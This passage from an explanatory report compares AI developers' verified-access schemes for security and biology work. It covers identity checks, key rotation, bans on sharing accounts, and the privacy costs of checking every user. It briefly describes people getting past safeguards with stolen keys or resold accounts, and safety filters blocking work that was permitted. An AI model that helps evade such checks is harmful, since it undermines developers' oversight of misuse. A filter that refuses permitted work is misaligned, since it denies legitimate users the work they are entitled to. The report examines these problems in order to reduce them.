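The rules on biology contain no such exception. Anthropic bans modifying a biological agent to change how deadly or transmissible it is, or how well it resists medical countermeasures. The chikungunya project would probably fall under this ban no matter who approved it. The rules may differ because the owner of a computer system can accept the risk of a test, but nobody can accept the risk of an escaped virus on behalf of everyone it might infect.

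Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with some government customers, so a request that violates the policy from one account could be legitimate work from another.

### Who can get wider access

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models could do to checking who used them. All three large American developers now run verified-access schemes for cybersecurity. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak scheme and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

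| Scheme | Who can apply | What the developer checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, or business registration and the applicant's ID | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a weakness is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also accreditations, certificates or past test reports | Authorised break-in tests and the tools for them |
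| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, account security | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, security skills and intended use | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cybersecurity models |
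| Google, Fairwind | Organisations | Security history and record of ethical conduct | A Gemini model for finding and fixing weaknesses |

Most programmers don't need special access, since the ordinary models will review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data even in the highest tier.

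The schemes are still small. Google's has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), and OpenAI's has 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water companies, local governments and community banks that can't afford large security teams.

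Biologists got access later. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with looser filters for vetted customers. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply, and the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

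### Keeping strangers out of approved accounts

An approved account is a better target for thieves than an ordinary one. The hacker who attacked European parties used only other companies' exposed access keys, and with a verified company's key he could also have got past some of the filters. Anthropic therefore requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting access keys in this tier. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI later moved it to 1 October.

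The developers also try to prevent what happened with Meta's Chinese agencies, which let strangers use protected accounts. OpenAI and Google forbid participants from reselling or sharing access. Anthropic requires a separate review before a security firm can use its approved account for clients. In the main version, the firm's staff run Claude and check the results, and clients never message it themselves. A firm that let strangers in would break the terms and could lose its access.

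Verification can't guarantee good behaviour. Distillers, for example, exploited Anthropic's earlier programme for security researchers. That is presumably why Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data, which lets it compare what they do with what they promised.

### Blocked before approval and after it

AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It called the block correct and suggested that public work, such as published findings and conference talks, decides who gets in. Such work is easy to check and hard to fake, but relying on it favours people who already have a reputation. Under Anthropic's current rules, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference to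 get Red Team Access, none of which a talented beginner has.

Anthropic warns approved participants that its filters may still block permitted work. In a letter dated September, Anthropic (2026) asked customers whose work was blocked to confirm that they were using the approved account and then report the block on a special form. These reports are useful because Anthropic has already checked the identity and purpose of the people sending them. If a filter stops 200 messages from approved testers and 150 turn out to be permitted, Anthropic can see the filter's errors more clearly than it could from anonymous complaints.

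A developer can also make mistakes in the identity check itself. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

### Checking a few people or everyone

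Taiwan made Meta check every advertiser, while AI developers mostly check customers who ask for more access. The second approach is far cheaper. At $20 each, the minimum in the quote that Meta turned down, checking 20,000 security professionals would cost $400,000, and checking Anthropic's roughly 40 million customers would cost $800 million. Anthropic could afford the larger sum, about 2.4 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But it might lose more than that from customers who left rather than show a passport, as Meta expected with its advertisers.

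The cheaper approach also puts the burden on people who benefit from it. An honest tester gets a better tool by showing her passport, whereas honest advertisers in Taiwan gain nothing new by showing theirs.

But a check on sensitive work doesn't stop misuse that needs no sensitive answers. The fake dating apps used Claude to flirt, the Iranian propagandists used ChatGPT to polish articles, and the consultant in Mali needed a good software engineer. None of them would have had to apply for verified access. They would still face the ordinary filters and the risk of a ban, but a replacement account is cheap.

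Checking everyone's identity would make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic once found a network with more than 20,000 accounts. If its operator had to pay $30 for each borrowed identity, rebuilding the network would cost more than $600,000. A company copying Claude to train its own model might pay that, but someone reselling cheap access to students probably couldn't. If the results resembled Taiwan's, the checks would reduce abuse without ending it.

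### Objections to checking everyone

People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and checking every user's identity would link those conversations to legal names. When Claude's identity checks appeared in April 2026, TechRadar reported fears that Anthropic would use the data for other purposes, which Anthropic denied. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that the company hadn't specified which uses would trigger a check.

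According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an outside company called Persona holds the passport pictures and selfies, and Anthropic doesn't copy them or train models on them. Anthropic can look at the records when necessary, for example to decide an appeal, and will hand them over if the law requires it. This policy is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic will misuse the pictures, but a weaker one to the fear that a court, a government or a thief could connect a person's name with years of private conversations. Many paying customers have already given their names to a card company, so a universal check would affect people with free accounts most.

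Some people couldn't pass an identity check. Anthropic accepts only a physical, undamaged government document with a photograph, and rejects photocopies, digital driving licences and temporary paper documents. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It also occasionally asks ordinary users for identification and makes no exceptions, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Someone who fails a check for verified access can still use the ordinary model, but would lose the service altogether if everyone had to be checked.

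Developers could limit the harm by checking only accounts that give them some reason for suspicion. Anthropic already does this when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. But who must show a passport then depends on the company's detectors, so an honest engineer who has moved from Shanghai to Singapore will be asked for one more often than her neighbours, although she can clear herself in minutes.

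A single developer that checked everyone would also lose customers, honest and dishonest, to rivals that didn't. A law could remove that disadvantage. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained very powerful AI models. The department could exempt a company that ran a good enough programme against abuse. The proposal targeted people who rent computers to run their own software, so it would not have required OpenAI to identify someone who only chats with ChatGPT. It also would not have revealed the customers of an unauthorised relay in Beijing, whose operator has no reason to keep honest records for an American regulator.
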